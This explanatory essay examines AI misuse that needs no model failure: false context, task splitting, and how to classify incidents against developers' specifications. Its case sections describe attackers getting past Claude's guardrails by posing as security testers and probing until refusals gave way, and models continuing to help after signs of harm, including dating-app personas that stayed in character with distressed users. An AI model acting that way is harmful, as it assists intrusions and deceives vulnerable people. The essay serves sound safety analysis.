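# AI misuse that requires no model failure, and what it means for safety claims

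## What misuse without model failure is

Misuse of an AI system means deliberately using it to cause harm, against its developer's wishes. Much of the research on misuse deals with people who trick a system into giving help that its developer trained it to refuse, but some misuse needs no such trick. Suppose two users send the same AI system identical messages, saying that they work for a security firm hired by a company and asking the system to test the company's network defences and list the ways an intruder could get in. One user is telling the truth, while the other has no permission and means to rob the company. The system gives both the same competent help, and an engineer who read either conversation afterwards would find no fault in its behaviour.

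Misuse without model failure is harmful use in which the model and its safeguards behave as their developer specified. The thief's conversation is an example. It worked because the thief gave false context, a believable but untrue account of the user's identity, authority or purpose. Task splitting is a related method in which the user divides a harmful project into requests that each look ordinary and so need little false context. Attackers combined the two methods in a 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude models.

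Security work is the usual example because honest practitioners also attack networks, with the owner's consent, and call it penetration testing. Anthropic's 2026 explanation of the cybersecurity safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 lists penetration testing among the activities where context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Both fields are dual use, meaning that their legitimate and harmful uses draw on the same knowledge or capability.

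### Safeguards, and what counts as a failure

A safeguard is any measure that hinders misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set for an AI assistant: training the model to refuse certain requests, checking users' identities, banning accounts, and running classifiers. A classifier is a separate automated system that flags or blocks requests or answers. When a classifier flags a request, the developer can refuse it or use a fallback, which sends it to a less capable model. On Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for instance, a flagged request for penetration testing may go to the older Opus 4.8. A false positive is a legitimate request or user that a safeguard flags or blocks, such as a penetration testing request from an honest tester.

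A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. The line between a jailbreak and a successful lie is less clear than the definitions suggest, and developers' own usage blurs it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that a claim to be a doctor or a penetration tester can make a borderline request acceptable. It also warns, in the same passage, that people use such claims to try to jailbreak the model.

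Whether misuse involves a model failure depends on the developer's specification. If the specification tells the model to help people who plausibly say they are testers, the model has not failed when it helps a thief who plausibly makes that claim. If it tells the model to refuse whatever the user says, and the model helps because of the claim, the safeguard has failed. Specifications can differ between products. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are acting in good faith. But it also supplies a small group of defenders with Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. An answer that would count as a failure in Fable 5 may therefore be intended behaviour in Mythos 5. Classifying an incident requires both the transcript and the specification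 that applied at the time.

Harm can also come from the model without a dishonest user. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts AI risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Misuse through false context is a little like a mistake, since the model doesn't know its answer will be used for harm, but the difference affects the remedy. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to cut mistakes drastically, because no adversary is looking for the gaps. A user who lies can look for gaps and adapt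 as tests close them.

### The information limit

A few lines of arithmetic show that no system can spot the thief in the example.

The request, the stated purpose and any attached files make up the text, which is all the system can see. The system blocks each possible text with some probability. The share of genuine requests it blocks is the average of that probability over the texts genuine users send, and the share of false requests it blocks is the average over the texts impostors send. If impostors send the same texts as genuine users, in the same proportions, the two shares are equal, so a system that blocks 90% of false requests also blocks 90% of genuine ones. If 1,000 such requests arrive and ten are false, that system stops nine impostors and 891 genuine users. Blocking 10% of requests at random would stop 99 genuine users but catch one impostor.

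The derivation does not depend on how intelligent the system is. A better model can detect fainter differences between texts, but it cannot distinguish identical texts.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) also concludes, without the arithmetic, that a system that judges content alone will refuse some legitimate users and let some adversaries through, wherever it sets its refusal line. *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), from the AI security company Irregular, calls both kinds of error inevitable under any refusal policy and advises developers to weigh them openly against each other. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask chatbots about security, reports boundary cases in which attackers' and defenders' queries look alike on the surface and give the model little to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*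 (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to repair a program or someone about to break into it.

The limit applies to every kind of response, not only refusal. A fallback, for example, gives both users the weaker model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, proposes an alternative to choosing between answering and refusing. It trains models to judge whether the output is safe, instead of guessing at the user's intent, and penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity. The paper reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was both safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful than the earlier o3. This is an improvement when a partial answer helps the honest user more than the dishonest one. Still, the tester and the thief get the same partial answer. If the tester's job requires exactly the part that the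 thief wants, the model must either give it to both or withhold it from both.

A model must treat identical texts identically, so the developer is in effect choosing a policy for everyone who might send a given text. Anthropic asks its models to think this way by imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. Suppose a fraction *p* of the senders are false, helping a false one does harm *H*, and helping a genuine one does good *B*. Answering is worthwhile on average only if *pH* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*. If one sender in 1,000 is false, refusal is the better policy only if the harm is more than 999 times the benefit. Some harms are that large, and Anthropic holds that models should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. It holds that other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible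 damage is slight.

### What loosens the limit

The result is strict only for perfect lies told to a system that sees nothing except text. Each of those conditions can give way.

Most lies are imperfect, so false requests usually differ somewhat from genuine ones. The total variation distance, *d*, measures this difference. It is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the share of false requests that fall in the set and the share of genuine requests that do. It is 0 when the two groups produce the same texts in the same proportions, and 1 when no text appears in both. The share of false requests that a system blocks can exceed the share of genuine requests it blocks by at most *d*. If *d* is 0.2, a system that blocks 90% of false requests must also block at least 70% of genuine ones. Blocking 90% of false requests and only 1% of genuine ones requires a *d* of at least 0.89,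 which means the two groups' texts hardly overlap.

Anthropic's changes to its biology safeguards in August 2026 show that the wording of a request sometimes distinguishes harmless use from misuse and sometimes doesn't. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. This was possible because a patient's question about a lab result does not read like a request for help with a pathogen. Anthropic kept the fallback for everyone in virology, toxicology and molecular design because, it says, sophisticated actors in those fields know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It plans to find out more about who is asking in those fields.

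Impostors also tend to get better at lying. Irregular points out that a user can easily change the stated purpose of a request or break it into harmless-looking steps. If a developer measured *d* on last year's impostors, the value may be too optimistic for this year's, particularly once people have learned which stories work.

An account's history is harder to change than the wording of a request. Irregular contrasts a new user who immediately asks for advanced attack techniques with a long-standing user whose record shows defensive research. History also helps against task splitting, since requests that look ordinary one at a time may form a recognisable sequence. But a patient adversary can still manufacture a history by spending time on dull work that looks honest.

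Identity checks bring in facts from outside the conversation. Wybitul argues that context a system infers from the user's own text is easy to fabricate, while a confirmed affiliation with a research institution is not. Developers now use such checks for trusted access, which means giving a restricted capability only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for a demonstration of a known software flaw. An ordinary account gets a warning or a safer substitute, while GPT‑5.5 does the work for a verified defender's account. A system that read only the text could not distinguish the two requests. But the check only establishes who the user is, and a verified professional can still attack somebody else's network.

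That leaves knowledge of the target. The tester and the thief in the opening example differ in whether the company agreed to the test, and the company is a better source on that than either user. OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Its verified account also got a refusal when the next prompt moved from building the demonstration to running it against a live system. Only the most permissive version, which OpenAI reserves for users who pass stronger checks, carried out that request.

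### Three questions for a safety claim

Developers make claims about misuse in two main kinds of document. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A model card, which laboratories often call a system card, is the developer's public document on a model's uses, tests, risks and safeguards. A developer who covers this kind of harm in either document has to answer three questions.

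The first question is whether harm counts against a safety claim when a user lied to get the model's help. It does if the claim is about the total amount of harm. Clymer and colleagues, for example, work through a case that aims to show that an assistant does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a threshold. Harm obtained by lying adds to that total just as harm from a jailbreak does. A developer may feel that it should not count, since the model did its job, and Anthropic writes that at least part of the responsibility shifts to a user who gives false context to obtain help. But safety claims are usually not about blame. A claim that said only "our safeguards work as specified" would leave this harm out, and a reader might not notice the omission.

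The harm from such misuse is measured as uplift, which is the harm expected with the AI system available minus the harm expected without it. If the thief in the example could have managed with ordinary hacking tools, the uplift is small, however improper the conversation. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the American standards agency, also considers only the additional risk a model introduces, and notes that misuse risk depends partly on attackers' resources and society's defences. The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic imagines a model that finds Log4Shell, a famous software flaw, in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, and again today, when every scanner detects it. The model behaves the same way both times, but the gain to an attacker falls from serious to nothing. Misuse is also hard to count, because a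 developer who cannot tell the thief from the tester when the request arrives cannot tell them apart in the logs a month later either, unless new evidence has come in, such as a report from the victim.

Last, the document has to specify how much residual misuse, the misuse that remains after all safeguards have acted, is tolerable. Few developers of a dual-use service that relies on text alone would accept what it takes to reach zero, because where false requests are indistinguishable from genuine ones, the service can stop every thief only by also refusing every tester.

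## Recorded cases and how to classify them

Public records of AI incidents rarely establish whether the model failed. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classifies a hacking case as an incident because a hacker used an AI system in an attack that led to theft. That test is reasonable for a list of harms, but someone writing a safety case also needs to know whether the model broke its rules. Retraining may fix a model that did, but it will do little for one that followed its rules while helping a user who lied.

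Three questions, asked of one answer at a time, sort the cases:

1. Did the answer break the developer's rules on the facts the model had?
2. Would it have broken them on the true facts?
3. Should any safeguard, as the developer specified it, have stopped it?

If the answer to question 1 or question 3 is yes, the case is a model failure, a class that includes failures of the safeguards as well as of the model. If only the answer to question 2 is yes, the model was deceived but acted within its rules. If all three answers are no, the rules allow the use.

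The facts the model had are the user's messages, any instructions from the business running the service, attached files and the results of commands the model ran. They include any signs that the user's story is false, but not conversations the model could not see. Anthropic's constitution for its models says that a model behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible interpretation of its information, even if the information later proves false. A model that believes an absurd story does not meet that standard. There are also a few tasks that the model should refuse whoever asks, and a convincing lie does not excuse helping with those.

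The true facts of a case include the user's purpose. Under the constitution, the model should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says he wants to kill his sister with it. If he doesn't mention this and the model explains, it has followed its rules, although the same answer would have broken them if it had known his purpose. A user can therefore deceive a model by withholding his purpose, just as he can by lying.

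Each question also has its own set of rules. The constitution guides the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds the user, and permits security testing with the system owner's authorisation or within a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Classifiers have their own specifications, which outsiders can seldom read, so many answers to question 3 are "unknown". It is better to record them that way than to assume the safeguard worked.

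### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

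A human operator chose each target. Software the group had written then split the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps, such as moving from surveying a network to breaking into it.

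Given the true facts, every one of these tasks broke the rules. It is less clear how the model should have judged them from the facts it had, and the answer probably changed as the campaign went on. The early work consisted of surveying systems and looking for weaknesses, as honest testers do, mostly with standard open-source tools. But Anthropic's account mentions only the operators' claim to be testers, and no evidence that any target had agreed to a test. Whether the model failed therefore depends on whether the rules let it take a tester's word that the target had consented.

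Which rules applied is uncertain. The constitution dates from January 2026, four months after the campaign. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, which is closer in time, added a section banning malicious compromise of computers and networks, while Anthropic continued to support searching for vulnerabilities with the owner's consent. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* says the change took effect on 15 September, about when Anthropic noticed the attackers, so some of the attack may have happened under the older wording.

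The later work is harder to excuse. Claude extracted data from at least one victim and sorted it by intelligence value, which a client would be unlikely to want from a defensive test. Anthropic writes that the attackers' software kept the wider malicious context from Claude, but also that Claude kept track of operations across sessions lasting several days. If an instance had seen both the break-in and the sorting of the data, it had good reason to doubt the story, and carrying on was probably a failure. It had much less reason if it had seen only a table of records to sort. The published account does not show which was typical.

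The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers afterwards. Anthropic does not describe how it had specified the earlier classifiers, so it is unclear whether they should have blocked the traffic sooner. The early tasks are best classed, provisionally, as cases of a deceived model. How to classify the handling of stolen data remains open.

Outside experts also wanted more evidence. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objects that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to recognise an attack. He also objects that the techniques were off-the-shelf ones that existing tools detect. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately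 with partners. That may satisfy defenders, but it doesn't help anyone classify the case. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for prompts, code samples and failures, which anyone classifying the incident would need. Prompts are the best evidence of what the model had been told, and without them outsiders have to rely on Anthropic, which has a stake in how the case is classified.

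Easterly also pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks the AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done as well. The 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work done by the AI, and is weak evidence of uplift. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the attack software and that this was the hardest part, though he thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. People compiling incident records should also be careful with the other numbers. CyberScoop described research claiming breaches at 30 or more organisations, but Anthropic had confirmed only a handful. The day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic corrected it from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

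### Was it a jailbreak?

In its announcement of the same title, Anthropic says the attackers got Claude to take part "by jailbreaking it", and then describes the two methods already mentioned, task splitting and a false story about a security firm. The full report calls the same step role-play and "social engineering" of the model. The false story also differs slightly. In the announcement, the attackers told Claude that it worked for a security firm, but in the report they claimed to work for one themselves.

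Whether the label "jailbreak" fits depends on what the developer meant the model to refuse. On one reading, that includes anything the developer would have refused had it known the truth, which makes every successful lie a jailbreak. The thief and the tester sent identical messages, but the thief's would be a jailbreak and the tester's an ordinary request, and no test of the model could distinguish them.

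The narrower reading counts help as a jailbreak only if the rules do not allow it given the facts the model was told. This reading is more useful for a safety claim because tests of the model can then find jailbreaks and training can reduce them. On this reading, the early tasks in GTG-1002 were not jailbreaks if the rules let the model believe a user who plausibly claims to be a tester. The later tasks may have been jailbreaks.

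Anthropic's label is a fair description of what the attackers tried to do. The company's *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass guardrails intentionally and gives jailbreaking as an example, and these users plainly set out to get round the guardrails. But it is unproven that the model was jailbroken, and the label could mislead a developer into thinking that a better score on jailbreak tests would have prevented the campaign.

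### The Mexican government breach

A second hacking case is a clearer example of model failure. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the Israeli company Gambit Security found publicly available evidence of attacks on Mexican government agencies, including long conversations with Claude. The attacker had told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty. When the instructions included deleting logs and command history, Claude objected that "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker then changed approach, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks.

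This case is best classified as a model failure. The model stated its grounds for suspicion, whereas in GTG-1002 we can only guess whether it had any. If the later requests came in the same conversation, the model's answers broke the rules given the facts it had. If they came in a new conversation, the classification is less clear, because the model might not have seen its earlier objection. But Gambit and Anthropic both call the case a jailbreak, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the attacker kept probing until he bypassed the guardrails, which implies that a safeguard should have stopped him.

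Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, drawing on Gambit's later technical report, says that the attackers needed about 40 minutes to get past Claude's guardrails, and that throughout the campaign Claude continued to question some requests, ask for evidence of authorisation and decline to make certain tools. A model can correctly refuse many requests and still fail to stop a campaign, because the attacker needs only the answers that get through.

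The extent of the damage is disputed. Gambit counts nine agencies and 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico's electoral institute told reporters that it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied one, and SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. These denials affect estimates of the harm but not the classification of Claude's answers, which is based on the conversations.

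OpenAI's part is harder to classify. Gambit says that the attackers asked ChatGPT how to move through networks and how likely they were to be detected. It also says that they built a program that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to turn stolen data into 2,597 reports on 305 servers. OpenAI told Claims Journal that it had identified attempts to break its policies and that its tools had refused them. Both accounts could be true of the data processing, since a request to summarise server records need not reveal that the records were stolen, and a model that complied would be a deceived model acting within its rules. The accounts are difficult to reconcile on the advice about detection, and the case remains unresolved without OpenAI's transcripts.

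Another OpenAI case fits the deceived class better. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an actor who asked the company's model directly for malicious code and was refused. The actor then asked for separate pieces of code that were not malicious in themselves, and probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. CyberScoop places such requests in a "gray zone", not strictly against the terms of service. But the rules allow them only if one ignores what the code was for. Given that purpose, the help would have broken the rules, so the model was deceived, at least if the requests for the pieces and the refused requests came in separate conversations. If they came in the same one, the model had already seen the purpose.

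### Weapons, procurement and dating apps

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes them as notable cases rather than typical misuse, so the mix of classes below does not show how common each class is.

The case Anthropic labels GTG-27006 concerns a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, likely for Russian government and defence customers. Most of this was office work: requests for quotes, tender documents and searches for suppliers. Anthropic says such activity is hard to catch because the requests "seem individually mundane". A request for a price quote, taken alone, breaks no rule that a model could apply, and this part of the case counts as one of a deceived model.

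The manager also had Claude write briefings for his director. These openly described the arrangements as a way to evade European trade controls and explained how the goods would reach Russia through a third country, so Claude was not misled about their purpose. It is arguable whether the rule applies, since the *Usage Policy* mentions evasion of export controls only in connection with weapons, and the goods were not weapons in themselves. But Anthropic treated the activity as a breach of the policy, and the requests were not borderline, given the openly stated aim of evading the law. Claude's answers were therefore probably model failures. The three questions apply to single answers because classifying the whole campaign as "mundane" would miss these failures.

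A case does not always belong in the deceived class just because the user lied. In GTG-17001, a China-based actor posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector while Claude helped him specify the control system for an anti-torpedo weapon. The policy forbids ordinary users of any nationality from using Claude to design weapons. Anthropic can agree different terms with government customers, but nothing suggests that this account had them. The lie may have made Claude less likely to refuse, but helping was a failure even on the facts he stated.

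The case of GTG-87001, a group in Yemen developing guided weapons, shows that whether a safeguard failed can depend on how its specification is worded. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because the group hid what its software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Each disguised request that got through was a failure if the developer had specified a safeguard to "stop weapons development", but may not have been if the specification was to flag recognisable weapons content. A developer could in principle reclassify failures as successes by rewriting the specification after the incident.

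One fraud case includes both classes. The app studio behind GTG-15001 ran more than 20 dating apps whose supposed members were mostly personas played by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, while the studio advertised the service as fully human and charged for messages. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that neither the deception nor the charging was visible from inside a conversation. Most of the replies therefore came from a deceived model. But in a small number of sampled conversations, including some where a person disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model recognized the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character. The constitution lets a business give the model a persona but not turn it against users' basic interests, so these few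 were model failures, as was any reply that denied being an AI to someone who sincerely asked.

The September cases also complicate question 3. Many of the actors reached Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, by disguising their location. A working region block would have stopped every answer they received, so on a literal reading all of these cases are safeguard failures. That reading hides the differences between them, since the same request from a supported country would have got the same answer. Question 3 is clearer if it covers only safeguards based on the kind of help requested, and breaches of the region block are recorded separately. Those breaches still count against any safety case that relies on the region block.

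### Biology, and whether "misuse" is the right word

Anthropic also describes five biological cases. In the first two, its classifiers largely worked as specified, blocking the original request in case 1 and limiting a researcher to the company's weakest models in case 2. Case 1 also involved a different kind of deception. The developers of a platform for biologists had Claude write much of the code that sent other companies' models the prompts Claude would refuse, and told Claude this was meant to fix excessive refusals.

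In case 3, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. The classifier did not block it because the work was dual use and its stated focus was weakening the virus. Cases 4 and 5 involved toxin research, largely with stated medical aims and state support. This work passed through the classifier "largely unimpeded", which Anthropic says "was by design". It had built the classifier to keep novices from getting information about known biological weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds.

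Developers rarely publish enough about a safeguard's purpose for outsiders to answer question 3, but here the developer did, and the answer is no. The answer to question 1 is also no, because the stated aims were medical or scientific. Nobody outside the research programmes can answer question 2 with confidence. Anthropic writes of the scientists in all five cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

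Some evidence supports suspicion. Anthropic says the actors tried to obscure the purpose of their research, and the researcher in case 5 told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain agents vague in progress reports. But scientists can have ordinary reasons for confidentiality. Evasion of the region block is even weaker evidence. By itself, it hardly makes work on a weapon more likely than work on a painkiller, because anyone in an unsupported country has to evade the block to use Claude at all.

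Even a user's sincere account may not reveal the true purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a researcher could mislead a model about the purpose of the work without lying.

Misuse requires an intent to harm, which nobody has shown in cases 3 to 5. In those cases, people broke access rules while doing research that could be turned to harm. "Misuse" is also a doubtful label for any use the rules allow. If a developer would have permitted an answer knowing everything, including the purpose, the use was not against its wishes. If harm follows anyway, the likely fault is a gap in the rules. Anthropic responded to these cases by arguing for trusted access, which would change the rules without requiring proof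 that anyone had lied.

An accurate label for cases 3 to 5 is "dual-use research by users who evaded access rules, purpose unresolved", though it is clumsier than "misuse". Listing the cases as misuse in a model card would accuse the scientists of more than Anthropic does, and omitting them would hide a risk that Anthropic takes seriously.

### The cases compared

The classes below are judgements based on the published evidence, and transcripts or specifications could change several of them. The safeguards column leaves out region blocks.

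| Case | Broke the rules on the facts the model had? | Would break them on the true facts? | Should a safeguard have stopped it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, early tasks | Probably not | Yes | Unknown | Deceived model, provisionally |
| GTG-1002, handling stolen data | Depends on what each instance had seen | Yes | Unknown | Open |
| Mexican breach, Claude | Yes, if in the same conversation | Yes | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Model failure |
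| Mexican breach, OpenAI's models | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unresolved |
| OpenAI, pieces of malware code | No, if in separate conversations | Yes | Unknown | Deceived model, provisionally |
| GTG-27006, routine requests | No | Yes | None known | Deceived model |
| GTG-27006, briefings on evading controls | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Model failure, probably |
| GTG-17001, anti-torpedo system | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Model failure |
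| GTG-87001, requests that got through | Varies with how much the group hid | Yes | Depends on the specification's wording | Open |
| GTG-15001, most conversations | No | Yes | Unknown | Deceived model, provisionally |
| GTG-15001, harm noted in the model's reasoning | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Model failure |
| Biological cases 3 to 5 | No | Unknown | No | Use the rules allow, unless a harmful purpose emerges |

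## What "working as designed" proves and what it leaves open

When a model follows its rules and someone who lied to it profits from the answer, the developer can truthfully say that the system worked as designed. This can mean that the system met its specification, that the specification was good enough, or that the developer is not responsible for the harm. Comparing transcripts with the specification in force can show that the system met it, but not that the specification was good enough. That depends on how the chosen rules compare with others the developer could have adopted. Responsibility also depends on what the developer knew and what it stood to gain.

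A model can work as designed even if the design is inadequate, because a specification can permit almost anything. If a developer specifies that its model should answer every request, the model is working as designed when it helps a burglar. More careful rules can also be inadequate. Suppose the rules let a model help everyone who sends a certain request, and one sender in 1,000 is lying. If helping a liar does 5,000 times as much harm as helping an honest user does good, the model does far more harm than good even when it follows its rules perfectly.

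Conformance doesn't clear the developer of responsibility either. A manager who gives a reckless order is still responsible when the staff carry it out exactly. Even if the rules are good, the developer may owe something to people who are harmed. A construction firm can have good reasons for blasting a tunnel, take every precaution and still owe the neighbours for their cracked windows. But a developer may be blameless for bad rules if nobody could have known at the time that they were bad.

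In the toxin cases, Anthropic said its classifier had worked as designed and then argued for changing the design, so it did not treat meeting the design as proof that the design was adequate.

### The case for the defence

The defence starts from the fact that a general-purpose tool cannot detect what its users intend. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether an AI model is safe by examining the model alone, because safety depends on where and how people use it. Their main example is phishing, which uses deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked web page, which the model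 that wrote the email has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

Disinformation works in a similar way. Even if a developer could train a model never to write anything false, a propagandist could have it summarise true news stories and then add misleading context themselves. This might work better than lying. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly lie outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

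Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, also recommends concentrating on the downstream effects of misuse, partly because sophisticated users can download open-weight models, run them on their own machines and remove the safeguards. If a hosted service refuses these users, they need some computing equipment and have to settle for a slightly weaker model. If so, a developer whose model helps someone who lied to it has often added little to the harm.

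That argument is weaker for the companies with the most capable models, because a refusal matters most for tasks that open models can't yet do. Judgements about it also go out of date quickly. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. Rescorla now describes AI models as very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The defence can also blame the user, who knew the truth, hid it from the model and chose to use the answer to do harm. If a burglar shows a locksmith a forged tenancy agreement and the locksmith opens the door, most people would blame the burglar and place little or no blame on the locksmith, because he checked.

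Refusing everyone also wrongs honest users, who lose legitimate help because of what strangers might do with it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions that many users had complained that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were too broad. In security, the people refused include those who defend networks.

### Objections to the argument from context

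One of the readers who objected to the 2024 essay, a law teacher, wrote in the comments on AI as Normal Technology that its case, or at least its title, was overstated. People can use aircraft, drugs and cars to do harm, but societies still care a great deal about the properties of these products and regulate them closely. The comment is mainly about ordinary or slightly careless use, so it doesn't directly answer an argument about malice, but its reasoning can be extended to malicious use. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators made airlines fit stronger cockpit doors, a change to the product meant to stop malicious people. The door works without identifying the hijacker because it keeps every passenger out of the cockpit, which barely inconveniences the honest ones.

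Another reader objected that the essay confuses the claim that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety with the claim that they cannot pose a safety problem. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or in how a company deploys it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

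Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They write that training models to refuse is not useless, and they make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then corrected themselves. A model has no information about whether the person shown has consented, so it can refuse those images only by refusing all intimate images. They still think a blanket refusal of nudes is worthwhile, while a refusal to write any email would be hard to justify.

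The correction weakens the defence. The model lacks the same information about the image and the email. The two cases differ in how much a refusal would harm honest users, and the developer has to weigh that harm when it writes the rules. The model's lack of information therefore explains why it helped the liar, but it doesn't show that the rules were adequate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think that working as designed clears the developer of responsibility. They call the idea that safety is a property of models a myth, and a convenient one, partly because it would make companies liable only when a model's safety guarantees fail. The claim that a developer owes nothing because its system worked as designed rests on the same myth.

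### The case against

A developer who says that its model only followed the rules also set those rules. Anthropic, for example, decided to block penetration testing in Fable 5 and to lift some safeguards in Mythos 5. In the locksmith comparison, the developer is more like the owner of a national chain who decided which papers the locksmiths should ask for than like the man at the door.

The owner of a chain also knows that some customers will lie. If one sender in 1,000 lies, and senders act independently, the chance that 10,000 requests include no lie is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. The expected number is ten, so the developer can't call these requests a surprise, even though it can't tell which ones they are. Developers also know some of the common lies by now. The attackers in both GTG-1002 and the Mexican breach told Claude that they were doing legitimate security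 work.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from beneficial ones, though the two see no legal tool to enforce this. Profit alone is a weak reason, since kitchen knife makers also profit from their products and few people would make them pay for stabbings. But a knife maker loses track of a knife once it is sold, while the developer of a hosted model keeps control of it and can monitor how customers use it.

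Only the developer can see an account's activity as a whole. The victim of a break-in sees one break-in, while the developer may see the same account preparing for several. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that reviewing an account afterwards is easier than judging requests as they arrive, because an analyst may have hundreds of queries to examine and can treat a completed attack as evidence of intent. In GTG-1002, Anthropic detected the attackers through their sustained activity and could connect about 30 targets.

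Attackers can make monitoring less effective by spreading their work over several accounts. There is also little evidence of how well monitoring works. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for anyone to know. Developers have since described more of the operations they disrupted, but not what share of all such operations they detect.

A developer's claim that it did not know about a kind of misuse also deserves scrutiny. When testers find that a model gives out dangerous information, the developer can train it to refuse and so avoid bad press. When they find that ordinary, permitted help can be combined into a working attack, there may be nothing to fix, and the developer would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model people could use for attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a developer is better off not finding out, and they want outsiders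 to lead this kind of testing. Anthropic's reports on misuse show that a company can resist this incentive, though the company still chooses which cases to publish.

None of this makes the developer solely responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the least-cost avoider principle, which assigns the duty to prevent a harm to whoever can do so most cheaply. For phishing, that could mean that email providers scan messages and AI developers look for accounts that produce fraud in bulk. Courts have their own tests for whether a design was defective. The liar's guilt is a good moral argument against making the developer pay for everything, but it doesn't show whether the developer did its own part.

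### Accidents in which nothing fails

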